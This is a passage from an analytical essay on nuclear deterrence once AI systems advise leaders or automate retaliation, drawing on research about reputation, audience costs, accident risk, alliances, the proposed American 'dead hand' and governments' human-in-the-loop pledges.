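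These differences matter because a rival compares what happens if it invades with what happens if it doesn't. In the running example, it gains 10 from an unopposed invasion and loses 90 in a strike. If a mistaken or unprovoked strike would also cost it 90, some invented probabilities give these results:

| The machine | Chance of a strike if the rival invades | Chance of a strike if it holds back | Value of invading | Value of holding back |
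|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes at random, whatever the rival does | 12% | 12% | −2 | −10.8 |
| Spins a roulette wheel only after an invasion | 12% | 0% | −2 | 0 |
| Means to punish only an invasion but makes errors | 12% | 3% | −2 | −2.7 |
| Always strikes after an invasion and never otherwise | 100% | 0% | −90 | 0 |

The rival does not invade when it faces the roulette wheel or a machine that always strikes after an invasion. It does invade when the machine strikes at random, because it is no safer if it holds back. A 3% chance of a mistaken strike is also enough to make it invade, although the threat is as credible as the roulette wheel's.

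Opacity has no row of its own because it leaves the rival unsure which row applies. Suppose the machine decides at random whether to strike, but only after an invasion. The rival thinks it equally likely that the machine strikes at random whether or not the rival invades, so it sees a 6% chance of a strike even if it holds back. Holding back is then worth −5.4 and the rival invades, although the threat would have worked if someone could have explained how the machine behaves.

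If the AI only advises a leader, its unpredictability matters even less. If a rival can't tell in which crises the AI will recommend a strike, the rival cares only about how often it will do so. The rival also knows that a sane leader could reject a mad recommendation.

### Would the rival notice?

Khrushchev's rivals watched him go red in the face, but software gives no such visible cues. Nixon's alert shows how little a rival may learn from military movements alone. If an AI system sent bombers toward a border, the other side would see the bombers but have to guess why the system had sent them.

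A human leader can explain a strange move. Kissinger met the Soviet ambassador in secret during 1969 and could have told him the purpose of that year's nuclear alert. A government that relied on an opaque AI system might be unable to explain its move, and its generals would be like General Wheeler, who took part in the alert without knowing its purpose. The rival would then have to guess the reason, and might connect the move to a different dispute.

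The government might also want to hide the system for the same reasons as Nixon. If voters punish a leader for seeming unstable, they may also punish one who puts an unstable machine near nuclear weapons, though Schwartz's experiments did not test this. Allies would also object. In 1950, after President Truman said he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister flew to Washington and obtained a promise that the United States would consult Britain before any nuclear strike. Keeping the system secret would avoid such objections, but a rival would have to know about the system to fear it.

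### Does a machine have to pretend?

Leaders have trouble faking madness because rivals know them. The Soviets regarded Nixon as a shrewd politician, and one Soviet official remarked that Nixon regularly exaggerated his intentions through alerts and leaks. Britain's ambassador in Moscow doubted that Khrushchev would become as dangerous as Hitler because he was "a normal human being, with a normal family life". The ambassador added that Khrushchev had lost a son in the Second World War, which suggested that he understood what people would lose in another war.

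A leader who seems indifferent to the destruction of cities may be suspected of faking, because he has a son to lose or a past as a cautious politician. A machine avoids this problem. It has neither, and its designers can leave out any concern for cities, so its indifference would be real. A rival that had inspected such a system and seen it switched on would have better grounds for fear than anyone at Khrushchev's dinner table had.

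But the rival would still wonder whether a sane government would leave the machine running in a crisis. The government would have to pretend that nobody will intervene, rather than that its leader is erratic. In his first term, Trump had wanted his negotiators to tell the South Koreans that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute" of their trade agreement. His economic adviser Gary Cohn reportedly stopped him by taking from his desk a letter that would have ended the agreement. The engineers and officers around an erratic launch system would have even stronger reasons to disconnect it.

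Buying the system might also change what a rival thinks of the leader. The rival could take the purchase as proof that the leader has lost all sense of danger, or as a calculated move by someone who plans to stay in control. Reputations form early in a leader's time in office, so a rival seems more likely to see a calculated move if the leader has a long record of caution.

### Would it look like resolve or like a malfunction?

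A rival can infer a government's willingness to fight from a strange act only if it thinks the act was intended, either by a person or through deliberate design. Observers usually look for a motive when a leader does something alarming, but they may first look for a malfunction when a computer does.

A machine's errors can also go in both directions, whereas Khrushchev's outbursts all suggested that he might be more violent than a calm man would be. A machine that mistakes an exercise for an invasion may also mistake an invasion for an exercise. A rival that sees it malfunction could therefore think an accidental strike more likely and a deliberate one less likely. This is the worst combination for deterrence, because it makes holding back more dangerous for the rival and invading safer.

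A rival could look for a pattern in when the system becomes aggressive. McManus thinks emotional leaders have some bargaining power if provocation sets them off, because opponents can avoid provoking them. If a system became aggressive only when the rival's troops approached the border, the rival would probably infer a purpose, even without understanding the software. If the system also raised the alert when the border was quiet, the rival would suspect a fault.

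The system's past behavior matters too. Latham argues that Nixon could seem dangerous only because the American government normally looked so controlled, and that unpredictability loses its force once everyone expects it. Seanon Wong's work on the Berlin crisis, which McManus cites, similarly found that anger can have an effect when it comes from a usually stoic leader. A long-serving, reliable system that suddenly issued an extreme warning might therefore get more attention than one with a history of odd behavior. But engineers also expect to see a sudden change when reliable equipment breaks.

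A malfunction can still frighten people. In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's study, experts were more willing to retaliate for a fatal accident when the weapon used AI. A rival that fears a faulty machine might keep its distance, but it might also try to disable the machine or press its owner to shut it down. The fear gives it no particular reason to respect the border.

### Can an unpredictable machine promise restraint?

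A threat also implies a promise not to strike a rival that complies, and real madness does the most harm by making that promise unreliable. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017), the economist Sandeep Baliga compares a mad leader's threats to paying an employee at random, which gives the employee no incentive to work. To be useful, a madman would have to do something crazy when defied and be accommodating when obeyed, but Baliga says such a leader is "no longer mad".

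A simple machine could meet this condition better than a volatile leader. Engineers can write a rule that covers only one border, which gives the machine the combination McManus considers most useful, extreme preferences on a single issue. It would have no moods or growing ambitions, and a concession would not lead to further demands.

An opaque machine loses this advantage, because the rival can't tell how far its aims extend. It may have behaved well in every past crisis and still have a tendency that only the next one will reveal. Its owners may not know either, so even their honest assurances would do little to reassure the rival. They might also replace the software, and a rival that gives way to one version has no guarantee about how the next will behave, much as Canada had none when it renegotiated its trade agreement with Trump.

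A rival's demands may be less limited than they appear. In 1938 Hitler persuaded Chamberlain that his extreme demands would stop, and six months later German troops occupied Prague. A government that remembers this is unlikely to accept a rival's word that its machine will make extreme demands over only one border.

The owners could promise to switch an erratic system off as soon as the rival complies. That promise is believable only if they can control the system, but then they could also stop it after an invasion, which makes the threat less credible. Schelling's hypothetical roulette box avoided this problem because its owner could stop it only once the Russians had complied. Engineers building a real one would have to make it detect compliance reliably, and the rival would have to understand how it did so, which would leave only the result of each spin unpredictable.

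## Whose reputation is at stake when an AI system helps decide?

A rival that can't see how a government reaches its decisions can still look at what it did in earlier crises, and leaders often assume that rivals do. In 1950 President Truman said that failing to respond in Korea "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". If he was right, a government's record affects how believable its next threat is. Once an AI system helps make decisions, the rival also has to work out whether that record reflects the country, the leader or the AI system.

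### Does past behavior make threats believable?

In *Reputation and international politics*, the political scientist Jonathan Mercer (1996) studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation isn't worth fighting for. Drawing on social psychology, he argued that leaders attribute an adversary's firmness to its character but explain its backing down by the circumstances, and so don't expect it to back down again. By this reasoning, a state can gain a reputation among its rivals for firmness but not for weakness.

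Daryl Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, found that German leaders in the 1930s judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by whether those countries had kept earlier commitments. They believed the threats when the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted toward Germany. In a later book, quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, Press also observed that leaders who ignore an enemy's record still assume that the enemy is studying theirs.

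Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, think that such studies look for reputation at the wrong moment. Before a crisis begins, a state's record shapes what others believe about its interests. During the crisis, leaders may say only that the other side doesn't care much about the issue, without explaining why they think so. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 confident that Britain wouldn't fight. Their foreign minister had concluded from Suez in 1956 and later from Rhodesia that Britain always made a deal. Someone who read only the records from after the invasion would find no direct evidence of this reasoning.

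Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea on 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to full-scale wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. A country that had yielded without fighting scored 1 the next year, and the score fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero. Countries that had yielded the year before were more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as countries that hadn't yielded for ten years. Part of that gap arises because some countries get into more disputes of every kind. After they accounted for this, countries that had just yielded were still more than twice as likely to be challenged.

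A country might yield because of some weakness that the data don't capture, and the same weakness might invite the next challenge. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reduced this problem by comparing each pair of countries only with itself over time, and the effect remained. Their evidence for good reputations is less robust. Countries without a recent military victory were 50% more likely to face a challenge than those that had won the year before, but this difference appears only when the analysis accounts for how many disputes a country gets into.

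Countries that had no part in the original dispute reacted less strongly when a country backed down, and the chance that they would challenge it rose by about 60%. A country that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while backing down over other issues had no statistically significant effect on territorial disputes. So a guarantor that gave up part of one ally's land should expect a challenge over another ally's land, but giving way in a trade dispute would matter much less. A critic writing in War on the Rocks accepts that America's record probably influences its adversaries, but rejects the claim that the United States has to intervene in one country to coerce another.

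The disagreement over whether reputation matters has narrowed. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) describes recent books as an important step toward consensus that it does, and credits them with identifying when it matters most. In an experiment by Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021), ordinary citizens judged a state's resolve by its capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions, combining Press's criteria with those of his critics.

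Observers can still read the same record differently. After the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles into the sea around the island. Some foreigners took this as proof that China would use force, others as proof that it wouldn't carry out its threats. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 13,051 people in 11 countries in China's region for *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* People who disliked China expected it to be more resolute, and how much people disliked China predicted their answers about as well as how powerful they thought it was.

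### The country, the leader or the software

*Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) reports two experiments. In one, 1,804 Americans read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether it still had the same leader, and whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. On average, a record of standing firm raised the estimated chance that A would stand firm this time from 35% to 80%.

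Most of this effect remained when the leader changed, which suggests that it was attached to the country. Having the same leader in both crises made the effect 16 percentage points larger when the leader had very little control and 24 points larger when the leader had complete control. In a more realistic scenario about Iran, the figures were 5 and 11 points. Renshon and colleagues conclude that a reputation attaches most to whoever has the most influence over the decision, because that person's record is the best guide to what will happen next. They add that this requires observers to be able to see who has the influence.

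Neither experiment included an AI adviser, but the same reasoning should apply to one. If a rival thinks the leader nearly always follows the system's advice, the rival should study the system's record. Changing the software should make little difference if the rival thinks the leader mostly ignores the advice.

AI advice can also make past behavior less informative. Suppose a rival thinks a government is equally likely to be determined or hesitant, and that a determined government stands firm in 80% of crises and a hesitant one in 20%. The rival's estimate that the government is determined then rises from 50% to 80% if the government stands firm, and falls to 20% if it backs down. Now suppose half the weight in each decision goes to an AI system that recommends standing firm 60% of the time, whichever kind of government uses it. The determined government then stands firm in 70% of crises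 and the hesitant one in 40%. Standing firm now raises the rival's estimate only to 64%, and backing down lowers it only to 33%.

A leader who has less to gain from looking tough has less reason to fight over something minor for the sake of reputation. A rival that understands this will take threats over minor stakes less seriously. This effect would be smaller if the system worked from the government's own priorities. It would then recommend standing firm more often to a determined government than to a hesitant one, so standing firm would still be some evidence of determination.

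### Replacing the model or the leader

Suppose a rival has watched a government stand firm repeatedly and puts the chance that it will do so again at 80%. For an unfamiliar leader or system, the rival would say 30%. What happens to its estimate after a change depends on what it thinks produced the record:

| What the rival thinks produced the record | After a new model | After a new leader who keeps the old model |
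|---|---|---|
| The leader | 80% | 30% |
| The model | 30% | 80% |
| Equally likely to be either | 55% | 55% |

With these invented figures, a government that hides how much its software influences decisions loses some credibility whether it replaces the decision-maker or the software, but it avoids the largest loss. The figures probably exaggerate the losses because they leave out the part of a reputation that belongs to the country.

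A new model won't be completely unfamiliar to observers. Renshon and colleagues suggest that when a country's leaders come from the same schools or social group, observers have less reason to judge each new one from scratch. Likewise, a new version of a model from the same company, trained on much the same data, may behave like its predecessor. Switching suppliers is a bigger change. In Payne's simulated crises, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differed greatly in how they escalated and how reliably they did what they had announced.

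Governments may have to change AI suppliers for reasons unrelated to their resolve. In March 2026, contract negotiations between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down over the terms of use for the company's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026). A rival that had studied how an AI adviser behaved over several crises would then have to start again, and might provoke a small crisis to see what the new system does. Renshon and colleagues cite evidence that rivals are more likely to test new leaders.

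Retraining is harder to notice because the system can keep its name while its advice changes. A rival relying on the old record might invade just after an update made the system more hawkish, or hold back from attacking a government whose system had become more cautious. A rival with its own copy of the model could test it again after each update, but the government's version might have changed differently.

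To improve its reputation, a government that had backed down could announce that it had replaced the AI system that advised it to do so. The announcement would be easy to make, so rivals would have little reason to believe it, particularly if they had already caught the same government bluffing about automation. Even a real change of system may not help much. Among countries that had backed down, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no significant difference in later challenges between those that still had the same leader and those that didn't. Replacing an AI system probably wouldn't repair a country's reputation if replacing its leader doesn't.

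When a new leader keeps the old system, a rival knows something about its advice but little about whether the leader will take it, because the system's record comes from working with someone else. American officials had a similar problem after Stalin's death, when they tried to weigh Khrushchev's forceful personality against the party leadership around him. *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a chapter by the political scientist Danielle Lupton, reports an experiment in which people judged a new leader by the state's past actions together with the leader's own statements and behavior. Early impressions tend to influence later ones, so a new leader who visibly overrules the system in the first crisis may convince rivals that its advice hardly matters.

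### Audience costs

Backing down from a threat can also damage a leader's reputation at home. These audience costs may arise because voters dislike inconsistency or think it harms the country's standing. Researchers usually measure them by comparing support for a leader who threatens and then backs down with support for one who makes no threat and stays out. In one survey experiment, a president also lost support for promising to stay out of a conflict and then entering it, though less than for backing down.

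Fearon originally used audience costs to explain why democracies could make more credible threats than autocracies, whose leaders don't face voters. But Kertzer and colleagues found that people see democracies as less resolute. Audience costs may be real without making a threat more credible to a foreign rival, who might not know about them or might think voters fear war more than they value consistency.

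The political scientist Scott Sagan worried that such costs could leave a leader too little freedom to back down. American governments have long used deliberately vague threats to deter chemical and biological attacks. In 1991 the first President Bush warned Saddam Hussein that he would "pay a terrible price" for using such weapons, without saying whether the price would be nuclear. Sagan argued in 2000 that if a threat like this failed, a president would feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect his reputation at home and abroad, a problem he called the *commitment trap*.

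A later experiment tested the domestic half of his argument on 1,001 American adults. They read that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. In one version the fictional president only announced the intelligence. In another he promised a devastating response and said that "all military options will be on the table". In a third he threatened to use the American nuclear arsenal. In every version North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president retaliated with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

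After the vague threat, a president who used only conventional weapons was no less popular than one who had made no threat. He was also more popular than one who had made the same threat and then launched a nuclear strike. Only the explicit nuclear threat made a conventional response significantly less popular. Neither threat increased support for using nuclear weapons.

So the vague threat did not trap the president, at least with the public. In a follow-up with 151 people, the vague threat and the explicit one raised similar expectations of a nuclear strike, which suggests that people understood the hint but didn't treat it as a promise. That sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The president also retaliated in every version of the experiment, so it doesn't show what would happen if he did nothing and abandoned an ally. And presidents who believe that a vague threat traps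 them may act on that belief, whatever voters think.

A leader who says that an AI system is "assessing every option" has made a vague threat of the same kind, and could probably choose a mild response without much political damage. Backing down would be harder if the leader had published the system's recommendation to strike.

### Would voters blame the leader or the system?

AI advice could reduce or increase the political damage a leader suffers for backing down, depending on what the system recommended. A leader who followed advice to hold back could blame the system if voters objected, but one who rejected advice to strike and then lost the ally might face more anger once the recommendation became known.

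In the two-step game from the discussion of commitment, the guarantor gets −20 from backing down and −100 from striking, so an audience cost above 80 makes striking the better choice. Suppose that following advice to hold back cuts the cost by a third, and that publicly overruling advice to strike raises it by half:

| Audience cost without AI | No AI advice | AI advised holding back | AI publicly advised a strike |
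|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Backs down (−80) | Backs down (−60) | Strikes (−110) |
| 90 | Strikes (−110) | Backs down (−80) | Strikes (−155) |

The figures show the payoff from backing down. AI changes the decision only for leaders whose audience costs are already near 80. Secret advice has no effect on voters, but a leader might release a cautious recommendation as an excuse, and an angry general might leak an aggressive one.

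The closest test of both effects comes from criminal justice. In one study, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian. Some participants learned that an algorithm had recommended probation, and others learned that it had recommended prison and the judge had overruled it. Legal scholars had predicted that people would blame the judge less for following the algorithm and more for overruling it.

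Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. On a 100-point scale, people blamed the judge about nine points more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about six points more for overruling it. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. In a second study with 1,423 people, none of these differences was statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the advice changed blame very little either way. If voters treat presidents similarly, the two right-hand columns of the table should look much like the column for no advice.

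The participants' comments help explain why the algorithm was a poor excuse. Many thought judges should use their own judgment, and those who felt the judge had relied too heavily on the algorithm blamed the judge more. A president who abandoned an ally and blamed the software might well hear the same complaint.

Blame also varied around this average. Among people who read that the judge had overruled the algorithm, those who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. Overruling a recommendation to strike could therefore do serious political harm to a leader whose supporters respect expert advice, but almost none to one whose supporters don't.

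Other experiments find that people hold the decision-maker mainly responsible. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked people to divide responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser, on a scale where 50 meant equal shares. When someone followed advice to behave unselfishly, a human adviser scored 37.5 and an AI adviser 35. People also thought decision-makers slightly more responsible after following an AI than after following a human, but didn't punish them more. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone while an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one possible action. Those with fewer choices didn't hold the AI or its developer any more responsible.

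A judge's mistake is very different from a lost war, and voters may judge a president's decision by their party or by the number of dead. The judge study also covered only decisions that proved too lenient. It included no case in which a judge sent a harmless person to prison, which would more closely resemble a leader following advice to strike and starting an unnecessary war.

Leaders may still overestimate how much an AI system's advice protects them from blame. In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation from a risk-scoring algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline bail cases, and the researcher who found this suspects that judges expected part of the blame to fall on the algorithm. A president with the same expectation might back down on an AI system's advice and discover that voters don't accept the excuse only after the rival has taken the territory.

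Involving AI may also ease a leader's conscience. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide with a stranger and let them involve ChatGPT in the decision. About 35% did so, even though it took much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less. People who were normally generous were the most likely to involve it, which suggests that they wanted help with a choice they felt bad about. Some leaders would feel bad about abandoning an ally and others about killing millions of people, so a rival can't assume that easing a leader's conscience will always favour retreat.

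## Does a more credible threat deter better?

Deterrence depends on how much more dangerous it is for the rival to invade than to hold back. An automated response makes invading more dangerous, but if the machine could launch by mistake, it makes holding back more dangerous too.

Let e be the chance that the guarantor strikes a rival that has complied. As before, p is the chance of a strike after an invasion, L is the rival's loss from a strike, and G is its gain from an unopposed invasion. The rival expects (1 − p) × G − p × L from invading and −e × L from holding back, so it holds back when

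(p − e) × L > (1 − p) × G.

The left side is the extra punishment the rival expects for invading, and the right side is the gain it expects. The larger the margin between them, the stronger the deterrence. The following figures are only an illustration, with L = 100 and G = 3:

| Who controls the response | p | e | (p − e) × L | (1 − p) × G | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader | 5% | 1% | 4 | 2.85 | 1.15 |
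| A machine | 17% | 14% | 3 | 2.49 | 0.51 |

The machine's threat is more than three times as credible, but it deters less well. If e rose from 14% to 15%, the margin would fall to −0.49 and the rival would invade. The increases of 12 and 13 points are close to those in the first survey of the British public on automated threats, though MPs' estimates hardly changed.

When L is much larger than G, each point of accident risk cancels almost a full point of credibility (0.97 here). Automation therefore strengthens deterrence only if it adds more to p than to e. A machine that the rival expected to strike after 90% of invasions would pass this test easily, with a margin of about 76 even if e stayed at 14%. Automation can weaken deterrence if the rival doubts that the machine would strike after an invasion but fears that it might strike by accident.

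How long the machine stays on also matters, because it can malfunction in any year, whereas an invasion happens once. A 1% annual chance of a mistaken launch adds up to about 26% over 30 years.

### Can fear of an accident help?

Fear of accidents can also make a rival settle sooner, provided that settling ends the danger. If the guarantor keeps the machine off in peacetime and switches it on only after an invasion, a rival that does not invade faces the original 1% risk, while one that invades still faces 17%. The margin rises from 0.51 to 13.51 because the risk of a mistaken launch now falls on a rival that invades instead of one that complies. The Soviet Perimeter system was normally off, which made it better designed for deterrence in this respect than a permanent tripwire.

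The same pressure applies once a crisis has begun. If the machine has a 2% chance of launching by mistake each week, and a launch would mean a loss of 100 for the rival, holding out for another week carries an expected loss of 2. A rival that expects another week of bargaining to improve its terms by only 1 does better to settle now. If the weekly risk were 0.5%, the expected loss would be only 0.5, and the rival would keep bargaining.

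As in Schelling's brinkmanship, both sides share the risk of escalation, so the guarantor also has a reason to settle quickly, perhaps by giving up part of its ally's territory. The side that cares less about the territory is likely to concede first.

### Threats that nobody can call off

If a rival's patrol crosses the border by mistake, the rival can telephone a human leader, apologise and withdraw. It can't explain the mistake to a machine that launches whenever soldiers cross, so both the rival's mistakes and the machine's add to e. The rival could reduce the risk by keeping its troops well away from the border, which would suit the guarantor, but it might instead try to get rid of the machine.

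In the illustration, a rival facing the machine expects to lose 14 by holding back and 14.51 by invading. If it could sabotage the launch system with an expected loss of 10, including the chance that the attempt fails and sets off a launch, it would choose sabotage. Facing a human leader, it would expect to lose only 1 by holding back, so it would have no reason to attempt sabotage. The automated threat still prevents the invasion, but it provokes an attack on the guarantor's nuclear command system, which may be more dangerous than the invasion.

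A guarantor could try to prevent such an attack by showing that it will not harm a rival that complies. Patell and Guest study American promises not to threaten other countries' survival with powerful AI. They consider the danger that frightened countries will attack first. Their work helps explain why restraint is harder to prove than resolve, though it isn't about automated retaliation.

A government can prove its resolve by spending money that a less determined government would not spend. It can't prove its restraint this way, because an aggressive government gains more than a peaceful one from being left alone. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to either government, and the aggressive one would gain another 50 by exploiting its power later. The peaceful government would spend at most 10 to reassure its rivals, while the aggressive one would spend up to 60 to appear peaceful.

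Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that apply only if a government breaks its word, such as forfeiting assets held in escrow. Public promises can create a political penalty too, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country benefits. A survey experiment they cite, Takei (2025), did find that such audience costs can make assurances credible. Patell and Guest's most ambitious idea is to make the threatening action impossible, for example by building AI systems that can't or won't help with it. Rivals would then have to confirm that every system they know about is safe and that there are no others.

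Automated retaliation should be an easier case in one respect, because a government would gain much less from secretly keeping an automated launch system than from world domination. A penalty of realistic size might therefore outweigh the temptation, though hidden systems would remain a problem. Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures and renewing the assurance through regular diplomacy as governments and their aims change.

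### Would an ally trust the software?

A guarantor wants its threat to deter the rival and also to reassure its ally. A 10% chance of a strike may be enough to deter an invasion, but it leaves a 90% chance that the guarantor will do nothing if the rival invades anyway. The ally would prefer a much higher chance of a strike, which an automated response could provide. But the strike might hit the ally's territory, and a mistaken launch could draw the ally into a war when nobody had attacked. Automation therefore eases the ally's fear of being abandoned but increases its fear of being dragged into a war.

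Advice from AI leaves the guarantor's leader free to act or not, so it removes neither fear. It may also make joint decisions harder. Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that software that speeds up warfare will leave allies less time to agree. For example, if AI detects that a rival is about to move its mobile missiles out of their garrisons, allied leaders may have to agree on a response before the missiles disperse and become hard to find.

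Suppose a response needs the consent of three governments, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing in time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three agree is 73%. If a faster war cuts each government's chance to 70%, that chance falls to 34%. Time pressure therefore weakens a collective threat more than a threat from a guarantor that can act alone. However, if AI detected the build-up of an invasion force a week earlier, allies would have more time to talk, which could outweigh the effect of faster fighting.

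Allies may also disagree about whether to believe the software. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 25% of Americans trusted AI, compared with 40% of Poles. The share was lower in Japan (13%) and South Korea (17%), which both rely on American protection. The survey polled the public before most people had used a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of what ministers think today. But the differences suggest that Polish leaders could believe an AI-generated warning that Japanese leaders would doubt.

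An ally can ask a human analyst to justify a conclusion, but many AI systems can't explain theirs. If American software classified a Russian build-up near Estonia as an exercise, Estonian officials might have no way to find the error. Sharing data would help them check, but governments guard raw intelligence because it can expose their sources and the limits of their sensors. Sharing could also let a rival mislead the whole alliance by planting false data in the least protected ally's network. NATO's version of Maven gives members a common platform, which should make sharing easier, but it can't make them equally willing to rely on its output.

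A rival could also try to undermine trust within the alliance directly. Lin-Greenberg describes how it might circulate a fake video in which an allied leader questions the value of the alliance. If the ally believed the video, it might seek a settlement with the rival even though the guarantor was as willing to fight as before.

He thinks allies can overcome these obstacles with agreements on data and shared procedures, and expects formal alliances such as NATO to cope better than improvised coalitions. Under such agreements, an ally could accept the guarantor's use of AI advice if it trusted the guarantor's leader to reject bad recommendations. If the response were automated, the ally would have to trust the machine.

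### An American dead hand

In August 2019 the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated system of its own. *America Needs a Dead Hand* is about retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States, and focuses mainly on how little time there would be to respond. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine about 15. They quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes to respond.

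In Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. AI would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They stress that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Perimeter waited for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A system that acts while missiles are still in the air would have to rely on warning sensors, so a false alarm could lead directly to a launch.

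They also discuss three alternatives. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could improve its intelligence and adopt a policy of striking first when an attack looks imminent. Or it could place missiles near its adversaries' borders, so that they too have only minutes to react and might agree to arms control. This last option might also lead a rival to automate, since having only six minutes to react would give Moscow as good a reason to do so as it gives Washington.

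Lowther and McGiffin are fairly cautious about the technology. They write that AI "is no panacea" and has failed many times, and that a machine can't learn nuclear war by repetition as it learned the board game Go. They say their main concern is the shrinking time for decisions, whichever option the government chooses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) noted the proposal's "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, acknowledged that the response to the proposal had been mostly critical and said its provocative title was meant to attract readers.

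The case for automating the launch decision depends on how much an enemy doubts American retaliation now. Suppose an enemy would gain 50 from disarming the United States without retaliation, would lose 100 if the United States retaliated, and puts the chance of retaliation at 90% because some American submarines would survive. If the chance of a mistaken American launch is 0.1%, the enemy's expected payoff is 84.9 higher if it holds back than if it attacks. If automation raised the chance of retaliation to 99% and the chance of a mistaken launch to 1%, the difference would grow to 97.5. But the enemy was already holding back, so the United States would have accepted ten times the accident risk without changing the enemy's decision. Automation looks better only if new weapons have drastically cut the chance of retaliation. In that case, mobile missiles would also restore it, without handing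 a launch decision to software.

Perimeter may have led to some American restraint. Lowther and McGiffin write that once Washington learned of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership, which would have made Perimeter less likely to fire. If they are right, the Soviet Union, which had kept Perimeter secret, gained this concession only after the United States found out about it.

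### Bans and self-imposed limits

Critics of automation want governments to rule it out, but they disagree about how. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, wants the major nuclear powers to commit formally to human control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. He also proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading toward nuclear escalation, regular reports on how each military uses AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. The reports and audits would also cover decision support, which a ban on automated launch would not affect.

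*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) puts more weight on limits that each country imposes on itself, because international restrictions on AI are hard to verify. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly favours fail-safe reviews, in which a country examines its own nuclear systems for ways they could fail or be misused. A government can benefit from such a review even if its rivals refuse to conduct their own. But rivals may not believe the results, so a review could reduce the real chance of an accident without changing their estimate of e, and deterrence depends on that estimate.

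Perry World House thinks the common objection that AI will change too quickly for any agreement to keep up is overstated, because an agreement only has to keep up with how quickly militaries can adopt the technology, which is slowly. It also points out that testing practices for commercial AI are partly public, so negotiators could refer to them more easily than to classified programmes.

### What governments have promised

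Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the promises made so far. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs a person's authorisation to attack, and "on the loop" if a person can intervene but the weapon doesn't need approval. The main statements differ in whether they also cover the advice that reaches a leader:

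| Government | Statement | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| United States and China, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| China, November 2025 | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and weapons systems stay under human control | Unclear |
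| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop, in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" | Unclear |

Russia has not joined the joint promises and generally prefers to set its own rules for military AI. The United States had asked both Russia and China to match its commitment, as Thubron reports in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*, but so far only China has joined it in a statement. Russia did describe the "decisive role" of humans in its national report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). However, it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because it says they have no clear legal definition. India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control, while the list includes no statement from Israel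 or North Korea.

Russia has a point about definitions. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what governments mean by human control or a human in the loop. Even Perimeter, which had duty officers in a bunker, could have met a loose promise of human control. Lowther and McGiffin's system might also meet one, if a government argued that the president had made the decision in advance. The US Congress has adopted stricter wording, which requires "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A machine that carried out the president's earlier instructions by itself would not meet that requirement.

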